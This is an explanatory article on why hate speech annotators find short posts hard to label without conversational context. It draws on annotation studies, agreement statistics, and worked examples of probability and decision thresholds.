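# Borderline cases in hate speech classification: why posts are hard to label without context and how annotators cope

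## What hate speech annotators decide and what they are shown

Hate speech classification sorts text by whether it attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Platforms and researchers do much of the sorting with classifiers, programs that learn from posts that human annotators have labelled. Some annotators have training in the subject, but many are crowd workers whom researchers hire through an online task platform. An annotator usually reads one short post at a time and picks a label from a fixed list. Many posts are hard to label this way, and annotators often disagree about them.

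An invented example, roughly as it might look on the annotator's screen:

> @USER Great, more of them on our street. There goes the neighbourhood.
>
> Is this post hate speech? Yes / No

The annotator has eleven words and a placeholder where a user name used to be. Missing from the screen are:

- The parent comment, meaning the message to which the post replies. It would probably settle whether "them" means students, holiday lets or refugee families.
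- The sender, who might belong to the group in question and be joking about how the neighbours will react.
- The recipient, who could be an old friend or a stranger.
- The date, the place, and any picture or link that came with the text.

Labelling a post from its text alone is context-free labelling. The messages around the post, above all the parent comment, are its conversational context.

### From collected post to training data

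Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built a much-used dataset in the usual way for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from a list of hateful words and phrases and found 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term, leaving out the threads the tweets came from. Crowd workers received a definition of hate speech, a paragraph explaining it, and the tweet. They labeled the tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three workers coded each tweet. The researchers gave each tweet the label that most of its coders had chosen, dropped the tweets without a majority, and trained a classifier on the remaining 24,802.

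The label with the most votes becomes the gold label, which later users of the dataset treat as correct. It doesn't show how close the vote was. In this dataset, a majority of coders chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets, but all of them did for only 1.3%. So for roughly three out of four tweets labeled hate speech, at least one coder chose a different label.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 48 settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority, 27 brought in further annotators and nine discarded the disputed posts. Discarding them makes a dataset cleaner but removes many of the posts that were hard to judge.

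Collecting more judgments per post makes it easier to see which posts are borderline. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues collected five judgments on each of 80,000 tweets, using four labels (abusive, hateful, normal and spam). At least four of the five workers agreed on about 56% of the tweets. For about 7.5%, the winning label had only two votes. These figures probably overstate how well workers agree on harder posts, because four fifths of all judgments were "normal" or "spam", which are mostly easy cases. In an earlier trial, the same team took 88 tweets that workers had already judged inappropriate and asked 10 to 20 workers to classify each one using a longer list of labels. The workers disagreed on most of them.

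### Why the post arrives alone

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) listed ten public datasets of toxic language in *Toxicity Detection* and found that annotators had been shown any context in only three. Gao (2017) had already complained of the same lack of context in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*.

Money is part of the reason context gets left out. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, spent about $5,000 on three judgments for each of 9,667 tweets, or about 17 cents a judgment. Founta and colleagues initially paid 5 cents for a batch of ten tweets. Adding parent comments gives workers more to read, which raises the cost, and workers may skip them anyway. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers several preceding comments, they tended to ignore the context completely.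 The team then showed only the parent comment and the discussion title, and added a question that workers could not sensibly answer without reading the parent comment.

Privacy measures also limit what a dataset keeps. Wang and colleagues found that some researchers who anonymise a dataset for release publish only the posts' ID numbers, so a post its author deletes also disappears from the dataset. The others publish the text but remove whatever identifies people, so the dataset no longer shows who sent each post.

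A team that wants to add the surrounding conversation to a dataset later may also find that it has gone, because platforms often remove abusive tweets and the licence on tweets did not allow anyone to store the text elsewhere. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by discarding every reply from their German dataset about the refugee crisis, since a reply may make sense only next to the tweet it answers. They also removed retweets, near-duplicates, tweets with links or pictures, and finally any tweet they found hard to understand, leaving 541 of the original 13,766 tweets.

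Many classifiers take a single piece of text as input, and adding the conversation has not reliably helped them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried a range of ways to include the parent comment and found no evidence of better performance. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which simply appending the context made a classifier worse. Some teams now build both kinds of model. For example, *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) presents one model that reads only the reply and another that also reads the text it answers.

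Annotators could read the thread even if the classifier never does, so the classifier argument is a weaker reason to hide it from them than it seems. But if they did, the classifier would be trained on labels that depend on information missing from its input.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Annotators decide different things depending on which of these words the question uses. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that the speaker intends to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. They distinguish it from offensive language, which can use the same words without that purpose, as when people quote rap lyrics. Founta and colleagues showed their workers a similar definition, but it also allows an individual as the target and lists the attributes that count, including race, religion and disability.

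Twitter's 2016 rule, which Ross and colleagues used, is narrower. It bars promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, on the basis of a listed attribute. Pavlopoulos and colleagues use an earlier definition of toxicity: a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Under this definition, a comment can be toxic without involving a protected group.

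These definitions can lead annotators to label the same sentence differently. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which they call generalising and maybe unfair, but they say it is unclear whether it is already hate speech. An annotator using Twitter's rule would struggle to find an attack or a threat in it. Under the definition from Davidson and colleagues, the annotator would have to decide whether the sender meant to insult refugees, and one sentence gives little evidence of intent. The legal scholar John Nockleby's definition covers any communication that "disparages" a person or group for a characteristic such as race or nationality, and an annotator using it could reasonably label the sentence hate speech.

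Nockleby's definition is one of 493 that Korre, Muti and colleagues gathered for *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) from laws, platform policies, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers. The lists of protected groups vary considerably. An insult to people for their political opinions, for example, is hate speech only under definitions that include political opinion. Wang and colleagues found no reported definition of hate speech for 23 of their 135 datasets.

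Some labels make little sense for a post on its own. Founta and colleagues dropped "cyberbullying" from their initial list of labels, mainly because workers hardly ever chose it. They also noted that bullying involves repetition, which a single tweet can't show. They merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one label after finding that workers kept mixing them up.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

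Annotators also need to know whose judgment the researchers want. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. A prescriptive instruction tells annotators to apply the dataset makers' rule, whatever they feel about the post. If two annotators then disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the rule has a gap. A descriptive instruction asks annotators for their own view, so disagreement may be a real difference of opinion that the researchers want to record. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

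Many datasets fall in between. Röttger and colleagues examined 11 English-language datasets and could not clearly place two of them. One was the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, whose workers were given a definition but also had to judge the sender's intent for themselves.

To see how much the instruction matters, they took 200 tweets from the same dataset, all of which had split the original coders two to one. They replaced user names and links with placeholders. Sixty crowd workers in Britain, in three groups of 20, then labelled all 200 as hateful or not. The table gives the results. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

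| Group | What the workers had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Workers disagreed about as much when given a short definition as when given none. Detailed guidelines led most of them to agree, on tweets chosen because they had caused disagreement.

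That is a large effect, but nobody in the prescriptive group saw the thread or knew the sender either. The guidelines gave them a shared way to label posts without that context. Twenty people who follow the same rule can all misread the same joke, so a kappa of 0.78 is evidence of consistency but doesn't show whether the labels match what the senders meant.

Some instructions ask annotators to supply the context themselves. All three groups in this experiment had to imagine coming across the post on social media. Davidson and colleagues told their workers to think about the context in which the words were used, although the workers had only the tweet. Rahman and colleagues see such instructions as a way to make up for the missing information, but warn that they risk making the task more subjective. The worry seems right, since an annotator who pictures the neighbourhood post under a complaint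 about student parties is not really judging the same thing as one who pictures it under a story about asylum seekers.

### How much annotators agree

The measure that many hate speech studies report is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators label four posts as hateful (H) or not (N), and their pairs of labels are HH, NN, HN and NN. They disagree on one post in four, so observed disagreement is 0.25. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all eight (three H and five N), without replacement, are different. That chance is 2 × (3/8) × (5/7), or 0.536. Alpha is then 1 − 0.25/0.536 = 0.53, although the annotators agreed on 75% of the posts.

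Correcting for chance matters most when hateful posts are rare, and on an ordinary day they are very rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day, and an estimated 0.29% were hateful. If two annotators agree that 98 posts out of 100 are harmless and each flags a different one of the remaining two, they agree on 98% of the posts. But their alpha is just below zero, because they agree on none of the posts that either flagged as hateful.

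Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or about 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Ross and colleagues got much lower values. They asked 56 people whether each of 20 German tweets from their set of 541 was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty-five of the participants saw Twitter's definition above every tweet and 31 saw none. Across both groups and all three questions, alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and showing the definition did not consistently raise it. The researchers, who knew the definitions well, had reached only 0.38 when they labelled the full set themselves. They had already removed replies and tweets that were hard to follow, so missing parent comments can't fully explain the low agreement.

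For each tweet, Ross and colleagues compared the share of people in each group who called it hate speech. The two groups' shares correlated at 0.895, so the groups ranked the tweets in much the same order. People may largely agree on which posts are worse but disagree on where hate speech begins, though 20 tweets is a small sample.

Agreement in other studies varies widely. Rahman and colleagues got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 from workers who agreed 72% of the time, and they cite earlier studies with values from 0.19 to 0.98. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French, and 29% of the English texts got at least one yes and one no from annotators. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, rigorously trained annotators mostly passed the 0.667 threshold when labelling sentiment but agreed less on hate speech.

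The choice of posts affects these figures too. *AfriHate* (2025) reports agreement from 0.46 to 0.81 across its African languages, using another version of kappa. It links some of the highest scores to datasets whose makers had selected or filtered the tweets before annotation. Agreement scores from different studies are therefore roughly comparable at best.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German project that told its annotators to aim for clear examples and avoid the "definitional grey area". Annotators who label posts from real platforms can't choose their examples, so some will be borderline. A post is borderline if a careful annotator finds more than one label defensible. A split vote suggests that a post is borderline but doesn't prove it, since one of the voters may have skimmed the post. A post can also be borderline despite a unanimous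 vote, if all the annotators were unsure and guessed the same way.

Annotators can be unsure about a post for different reasons. The sentence about refugees and money would probably stay borderline even if they could see the whole conversation, because it is unclear where the definition of hate speech ends. Seeing the parent comment might be enough to settle the label for the post about the neighbourhood.

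## Why a short post can support more than one label

The invented post "They should all be sent back" is a call to deport people when it appears below a news story about migrants. Below a complaint about a batch of faulty phones, it is advice to customers. Someone else might be quoting it to condemn whoever wrote it first. An annotator who sees only the text has to guess which of these the sender meant.

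### Gaps in the words themselves

The main uncertainty here is what "they" refers to. Philosophers of language call the word an indexical, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry describes as an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. Its meaning stays fixed even when its reference changes. "I" always refers to the speaker. With "he" or "that", according to the philosopher David Kaplan, the reference depends on what the speaker is pointing at or intends to talk about. An annotator can't see the sender's intentions and doesn't have the thread that might reveal them.

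*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) includes the Reddit comment "Maybe they think human rights are for all humans". On its own, this could be a sneer at almost anyone. In the thread, it answers a user who had asked why Ukrainian refugees in Poland were joining a protest in a country that wasn't theirs. Annotators who saw the thread classed the comment as counter-speech, a reply that opposes hateful speech.

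Words such as "bank" and "bat" cause a different problem from "they" because each has a short, fixed list of meanings, whereas "they" can refer to any group. In "What a queer couple they make", "queer" may mean odd or gay. An annotator can find both senses in a dictionary, but not who the couple are. The dictionary may also lack the intended sense if the sender is using a coded word, an ordinary-looking word that insiders use for a group they dislike.

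Sometimes a post's meaning depends on an event it doesn't mention. "They had it coming" is probably about the losing team if someone posts it on the night of a cup final, but it may be about the dead if someone posts it the day after an earthquake. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, quote a tweet saying that George Floyd, whose killing by police set off mass protests in 2020, "cured Covid-19 and opened up the economy". To get the joke, a reader has to remember that crowds were protesting during the pandemic. An annotator who doesn't may read the tweet as nonsense or as mockery of Floyd.

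The right label also depends on who is talking to whom. "You lot can't cook" is teasing between two English friends. If a stranger says it to a family that has just opened a Nigerian restaurant, they may take it as an attack on Nigerians. The recipient's identity determines whom "you lot" refers to, and the sender's background affects whether the remark is an insult at all, most obviously with reclaimed slurs.

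### Asserting, quoting, joking or objecting

An annotator may know whom a sentence is about and still not know what the sender meant by it. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term "implicature" for meaning one thing by saying another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would mean only that she was going to work. Hearers have to infer an implicature from evidence, and in this example much of the evidence is in Alan's question.

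A short post can also carry a hateful implication that only its context reveals. "The new neighbour is Romanian" is a harmless answer to "What language are they speaking next door?" As an answer to "Who do you think took the bikes?", it accuses someone of theft because of their nationality. An annotator who saw only the reply would probably label it harmless without hesitating. Missing context can therefore lead every annotator to the same wrong label, rather than producing doubt or a split vote.

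Irony depends on earlier remarks in a slightly different way. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, argue that an ironic speaker echoes a thought, a remark or a norm while showing a dismissive attitude to it, whereas on the traditional account the speaker means the opposite of what they say. Someone who says "It's lovely weather" in a downpour echoes what everybody hopes for.

Their account matters for hate speech because it implies that some irony is harder to recognise than other irony. Almost anyone can recognise ironic praise of something that went badly, because people generally want things to go well. Ironic criticism is harder to recognise because the hearer has to know of someone who expected or wanted the bad outcome. Suppose John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament and Mary says, "John was certainly knocked out early." Her remark is funny to people who know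 that Peter predicted an early exit, but it isn't funny if nobody predicted one.

Posts that mock prejudice often use ironic criticism. For example, someone might write "Yes, the Poles have really ruined this town" under a report that Polish residents have restored the park, to make fun of people who had seriously said so. An annotator who sees neither the report nor those people's comments could read the post literally, as a hostile generalisation. Another who knows the stereotype may still suspect a joke, so annotators could easily disagree on the label.

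Even reading the whole thread won't always show whether a post is ironic. Sperber and Wilson argue that irony has no sharp boundary, and point to Mark Antony in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who repeatedly calls Brutus an honourable man, each time with more irony.

*Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981) connected irony with quotation. People use the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, and mention it to talk about the word itself or to report what somebody said. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply the distinction to counter-speech, which often repeats the words it opposes. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the longest sequence of words shared by both averaged 3.44 words. In one pair, the first writer calls feminism a divisive force in society. The second replies that people who have read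 only feminism's critics come to believe this, and repeats the phrase without quotation marks, which writers often omit online.

That reply is long enough to show what its writer thinks, but a five-word reply that repeats the phrase might not be. Still, repeated words don't explain all the counter-speech that looks hostile. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports that removing block quotes from counter-speech replies and replacing common slurs with "person" barely changed the replies' average toxicity scores. In that material, at least, people who opposed hate were often rude in their own words.

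Several of these doubts came up in a project whose annotators could hear the speaker. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,954 clips of English and Spanish speech, each two to eight seconds long. For each language, three members of the research team answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say" when asked whether a clip contained toxicity. All three agreed on 66% of the clips, two agreed on 32%, and each gave a different answer on the remaining 2%.

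The annotators then reviewed the results and discussed the clips that still bothered them. They could not tell, for example:

- whether a speaker who swore at some people was joking;
- whether a speaker was using a racial slur as an insult or as a reclaimed word, since the instructions told them not to guess who was speaking;
- what "this monster" referred to in a Spanish clip about the Middle East;
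- whether a speaker who said that God would accept people who stopped being gay was giving a personal view or reporting other people's.

The annotators labeled 40 clips "Cannot say", meaning they agreed that nobody could decide from the clip, and they failed to agree on another 8. These cases were only about 2.5% of the total, partly because the team let a majority vote stand wherever nobody objected. The clips often broke off mid-sentence, and many came from sermons or Bible readings, so the percentages don't apply to social media posts. But the annotators could hear each speaker's tone of voice, which readers of a written post cannot, and they still couldn't settle these cases.

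### Putting numbers on the guess

An annotator's guess about a post combines two things: how likely each context is, and how likely the post is to be hateful in that context. In symbols:

P(hate | text) = Σ P(hate | text, context) × P(context | text)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the products for all possible contexts. The table applies the formula to "They should all be sent back", using invented figures and assuming for simplicity that only three contexts are possible.

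| Context | Probability of the context, given the text | Probability that the post is hateful in that context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post is about migrants | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The post is about faulty phones | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The sender quotes the sentence to condemn it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.47 |

So the annotator should put the chance that the post is hateful at 0.47, even though the chance isn't close to 0.5 in any of the three contexts. The annotator is unsure mainly because the contexts support different labels.

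Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, makes this visible. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits: 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. Without context, H(0.47) comes to 1.00 bit after rounding, as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can be. In the migrant thread, the uncertainty falls to H(0.9), or 0.469 bits. In the phone thread it is zero, and for the quotation it is H(0.1), which is 0.469 bits again. Weighting these by the probability of each context gives the average uncertainty once the annotator knows the context:

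0.5 × 0.469 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.33 bits

Knowing the context would therefore remove about two thirds of the uncertainty on average. The remaining third comes from questions such as whether a call to deport people meets the dataset's definition of hate speech. When that is the only kind of doubt, as with the sentence about refugees living off our money, an annotator might start at 0.47 and still be at 0.47 after reading the whole thread.

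If an annotator's beliefs are consistent, learning the context can't increase their uncertainty on average, but a particular thread can. For example, the reply about the Romanian neighbour looks harmless until the annotator sees the question about the bikes above it.

Annotators have to choose the weights on the contexts themselves, and their choices can differ a lot. Someone who knows that the researchers collected posts by searching for words about migration might give the migrant context 0.8, the phones 0.05 and the quotation 0.15, which gives a result of 0.735. Someone who used to answer customer complaints might choose 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 0.20. These two annotators agree on how hateful the post would be in each context but disagree about which context they are probably looking at. Seeing the parent comment would most likely end the disagreement.

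### From a probability to a label

The annotation form usually accepts only "yes" or "no", so the annotator also needs a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. F is the harm from a false flag (labelling a harmless post hateful), and M is the harm from a miss (labelling a hateful post harmless). Correct labels cause no harm.

If the post is hateful with probability p, the label "hateful" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The label "not hateful" has an expected cost of pM. The label "hateful" is the cheaper choice when

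(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and so

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold for flagging a post is the harm of a false flag divided by the sum of the harms of a false flag and a missed hateful post. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) applies the same reasoning to classifiers whose errors carry different penalties.

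Suppose two annotators, Ada and Ben, both put the chance that "They should all be sent back" is hateful at 0.47. Ada thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false flag, because a hateful post that stays up can hurt people. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, so she labels the post hateful. Ben thinks it is twice as bad to accuse an innocent person as to miss a hateful post. His threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3, so he labels it not hateful. A majority vote would count one of them as wrong, even though neither misread the post or was careless.

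Annotators don't do this arithmetic, and few could say what their threshold is. But the example shows that two people can hold the same beliefs about a post and still label it differently. If Ada and Ben see the thread, the probability becomes 0.9, 0 or 0.1, and each of these is either above both thresholds or below both. They would then choose the same label in every case, although they still disagree about which mistake is worse. Their different values affect the label only while the probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

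### Missing information, vague rules and different values

A post can be borderline for three reasons, and context is a remedy for only one of them.

- Information is missing, so the annotator can't tell what the post means. Context can cure this if the thread contains the answer.
- The rule is vague. The annotator understands the post, but the definition doesn't say whether that kind of post counts. More context won't fill a gap in the definition. More detailed guidelines can, as they did for the prescriptive group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.
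- Annotators have different values. They may understand the post and the rule in the same way but disagree about how much offence is tolerable or which mistake is worse. Context can make the disagreement irrelevant to a particular post, as it did for Ada and Ben, but it doesn't change their values.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) groups the reasons for disagreement about toxicity in much the same way, into differences between raters, problems in the text and unclear task descriptions. It adds "true" randomness, which can make raters disagree about a post that isn't borderline.

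Sandri and colleagues tried to count the causes of disagreement between annotators. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet in their dataset as offensive or not. A linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which the workers had disagreed and identified the main cause of each disagreement. The linguist chose subjectivity for 66%, ambiguity for 20%, missing information for 14% and carelessness for less than 1%. Ambiguity includes sarcasm and reported speech, which the surrounding conversation can often clear up. On these figures, context might have helped with up to about a third of the tweets, while most of the disagreement came from differences in personal judgment.

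There are reasons to doubt that split. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the linguist most often paired subjectivity with missing information. Nobody asked the crowd workers why they had chosen their labels, so the linguist inferred personal bias from signs such as a divisive topic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, makes the similar point that the scheme treats the annotator's identity as something to infer from the text. The scheme also has no category for vague rules, so some of the disagreements they caused probably ended up under subjectivity. A second linguist who repeated the work on 200 tweets reached only moderate agreement with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, another measure that corrects for chance), which suggests that the cause of a disagreement is also hard to label.

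A more direct way to see the effect of the rule is to keep the posts the same and change how annotators read them. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, did this with 100 random posts from each of three datasets: HateXplain, Jigsaw and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). The researchers themselves labelled each post as offensive, normal or undecided under three readings:

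- Strict: one offensive word makes the whole post offensive, and a post without any is normal.
- Relaxed: the annotator considers whether the post could be toxic or normal whoever wrote it. It can be offensive without containing an offensive word.
- Inferred group: the annotator imagines that the sender belongs to the group the post is about.

All five researchers labelled the HateXplain and Jigsaw posts, and three labelled those from SBIC. The table shows how often the majority label stayed the same between readings.

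| Labels compared | HateXplain | Jigsaw | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and relaxed | 87% | 95% | 59% |
| Relaxed and inferred group | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Strict and the dataset's original label | 77% | 91% | 54% |
| Relaxed and the dataset's original label | 80% | 92% | 86% |

In SBIC, 41 of 100 posts changed labels between the strict and relaxed readings. Many offensive posts in that dataset are jokes that insult people by implication, without offensive words, so they count as normal under a rule based on such words. The high figures for Jigsaw are less informative because only nine of its 100 posts were offensive to begin with.

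When annotators imagined that a member of the group had sent the post, at most four labels in 100 changed compared with the relaxed reading. This is weak evidence that the sender rarely matters, because the guidelines told annotators to choose "offensive" whenever they couldn't imagine a member saying such a thing, and nobody knew who had written the post.

Telling annotators which reading to use did not reliably make them agree more. They were unanimous on 58% to 67% of the HateXplain and SBIC posts, depending on the reading, while the original annotators had been unanimous on 62% and 75%. The wording of the relaxed reading may partly explain this, since almost any post could be toxic or normal in some situation. Group sizes also differed, and larger groups are unanimous less often. On the HateXplain posts, unanimity fell from 81% with two annotators to 56% with five. Arhin and colleagues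 present their results as propositions for larger studies to test.

Some posts are difficult to place in any context. One from HateXplain consists of the words "why Arabs lose wars". It might be a taunt, or the title of an article on military history. An annotator can label it easily by following a rule about offensive words, but still doesn't know whether it is a taunt or a title.

Schouten and colleagues' dataset shows how much annotators can disagree even when they see the conversation. The researchers showed annotators chains of four to ten Reddit comments, along with any text from the original post. For each of six languages, three fluent speakers judged whether a comment might be toxic. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. Nobody labelled the same comments without the thread, so we can't tell from these figures how much the thread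 helped. The task was also harder than usual, because a language model had selected threads likely to contain toxic comments.

The researchers then looked more closely at 47 English comments that the annotators had agreed were toxic and implied something harmful, but whose implications they had often described differently. For each detail the researchers compared, such as whom a comment was about, the annotators had given the same answer, corrected a slip or accepted the other answers as equally right in at least 72% of the comments. In most of the remaining cases, they still disagreed but considered the other annotators' readings valid.

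## How labels change when the conversation is shown

Researchers measure the effect of context by collecting labels for the same posts with and without the conversation shown. In ordinary samples, the yes-or-no label changes for about 5% to 13% of posts. The share is higher in samples built by searching for hateful words. Results differ on whether context makes posts look more or less hostile, and some later papers misreport the direction of an earlier result.

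Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2022, but their findings still matter because using the conversation is "still not the norm" in detection systems, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*.

### How often a label changes

In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two separate groups of crowd workers judge the toxicity of 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Each group gave three judgments per comment. The group without context labeled 11 comments toxic (4.4%), and the group with context labeled 16 (6.4%). Nine comments were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it, so context changed 13 labels (5.2%).

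One of the four reads "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", which looks vicious without the parent comment. In the parent, an editor worries about how people might interpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, and the person replying is asking what the editor means.

Thirteen changes are too few to show whether context tends to raise or lower labels. If both were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would come up by chance about 27% of the time. The researchers do report a statistically significant rise, using a different test. In a much larger sample, workers judged 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with it. They labeled 59 comments toxic without context (0.6%) and 151 with it (1.5%). That gap is too large to be due to chance, but since the two sets contain different comments, it doesn't show how many individual labels context would have changed. The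 workers with context also had to say whether the parent comment was more or less toxic than the reply, which may have made them more alert to toxicity.

A year later, several of the same researchers got a result in the opposite direction. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, used 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments on news articles. About ten annotators had already judged each comment without its parent. The team paid five new annotators per comment to judge it with the parent. They then calculated a context sensitivity score, δ (delta), for each post p:

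δ(p) = s_without(p) − s_with(p)

Here s_without is the share of annotators who called the post toxic when they saw only its text, and s_with is the share who did so when they also saw the parent. A positive δ means the post looked less toxic in context. For example, 70% of annotators who didn't see the parent called one comment toxic because it accused somebody of "innate bigotry and racism". None did when they saw the parent, which complained about people who had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do it again, so the comment's δ is 70 percentage points. Another comment, "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", went from about 37% without the parent to 80% with it, so its δ is about −43 points.

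The score was zero for 66.1% of the comments, positive for 24.3% and negative for 9.6%. When the researchers converted the shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same and 5.3% changed, which is very close to the 5.2% from Wikipedia.

Toxicity scores fell about 2.5 times as often as they rose when the parent comment was shown, but the number of annotators probably accounts for part of that. Suppose each annotator has a 2% chance of calling a certain harmless comment toxic, whether or not they see the parent. At least one of the ten annotators who don't see it will do so 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the five who do, so the score will fall more often than it rises. On comments that hardly anyone finds toxic, which were the great majority here, this alone could make falls nearly twice as common as rises. The researchers also found fewer comments with a toxicity score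 above 0.2 when the parent was visible, which is harder to explain this way. So context probably did make the comments look somewhat less toxic, but by less than the ratio of 2.5 suggests. The two sets of labels also came from different projects on different crowdsourcing platforms, and δ would also shift if one group of workers was stricter.

### Tweets that stopped looking abusive

The largest fall in abusive labels comes from a study of Twitter. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) searched the dataset by Founta and colleagues and found 8,018 tweets that were still online and had at least one earlier tweet in their thread. Crowd workers judged whether each tweet was abusive after reading everything before it in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets alone. Each tweet got three judgments per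 round. The majority labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the thread and 800 (10%) with it.

Much of the difference comes from swearing. One user wrote out an angry phone call they were about to make to someone who had ignored their email, and another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." On its own, the reply reads like the end of an argument. The researchers checked every tweet against a list of profanities and measured how strongly profanity was associated with the label "abusive", on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 for tweets shown in their threads.

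Menini and colleagues also report that the workers found fewer tweets abusive as threads got longer. The table shows percentages calculated from their counts.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive without the thread | Abusive with the thread | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

Tweets from long threads were less likely to be labelled abusive even when workers saw them alone, which accounts for part of this pattern. But the relative fall in abusive labels also grows with thread length, so the extra context probably had some effect too.

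Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined every tweet in this dataset whose label had changed. They use "toxic" for what the original team called abusive. They count 1,070 changed tweets and give this as 12% of the total. Of the changes, 81% were from toxic to non-toxic and 19% went the other way. The changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, which leaves a net fall of:

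12% × (81% − 19%) = 7.4 percentage points

This accounts for most of the 8.4-point fall that Menini and colleagues observed, from 18.4% to 10.0%. The rest is mainly due to an error in the percentage, since 1,070 out of 8,018 is 13.3%. With that figure, the net fall is 8.3 points.

One member of the team then read all 1,070 tweets with their threads and sorted them by why the label had changed.

| Reason for the change | Share of changed labels |
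|---|---|
| Context was needed to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The label without context was wrong, and context wasn't needed to see that | 21% |
| The label with context was wrong, possibly because the context misled the workers | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% |

One post that needed context is a story about someone who bites into a toaster pastry, finds egg and cheese inside and calls the pastry a "hoe". In one of the arbitrary cases, a user swears at someone while claiming to be relaxed.

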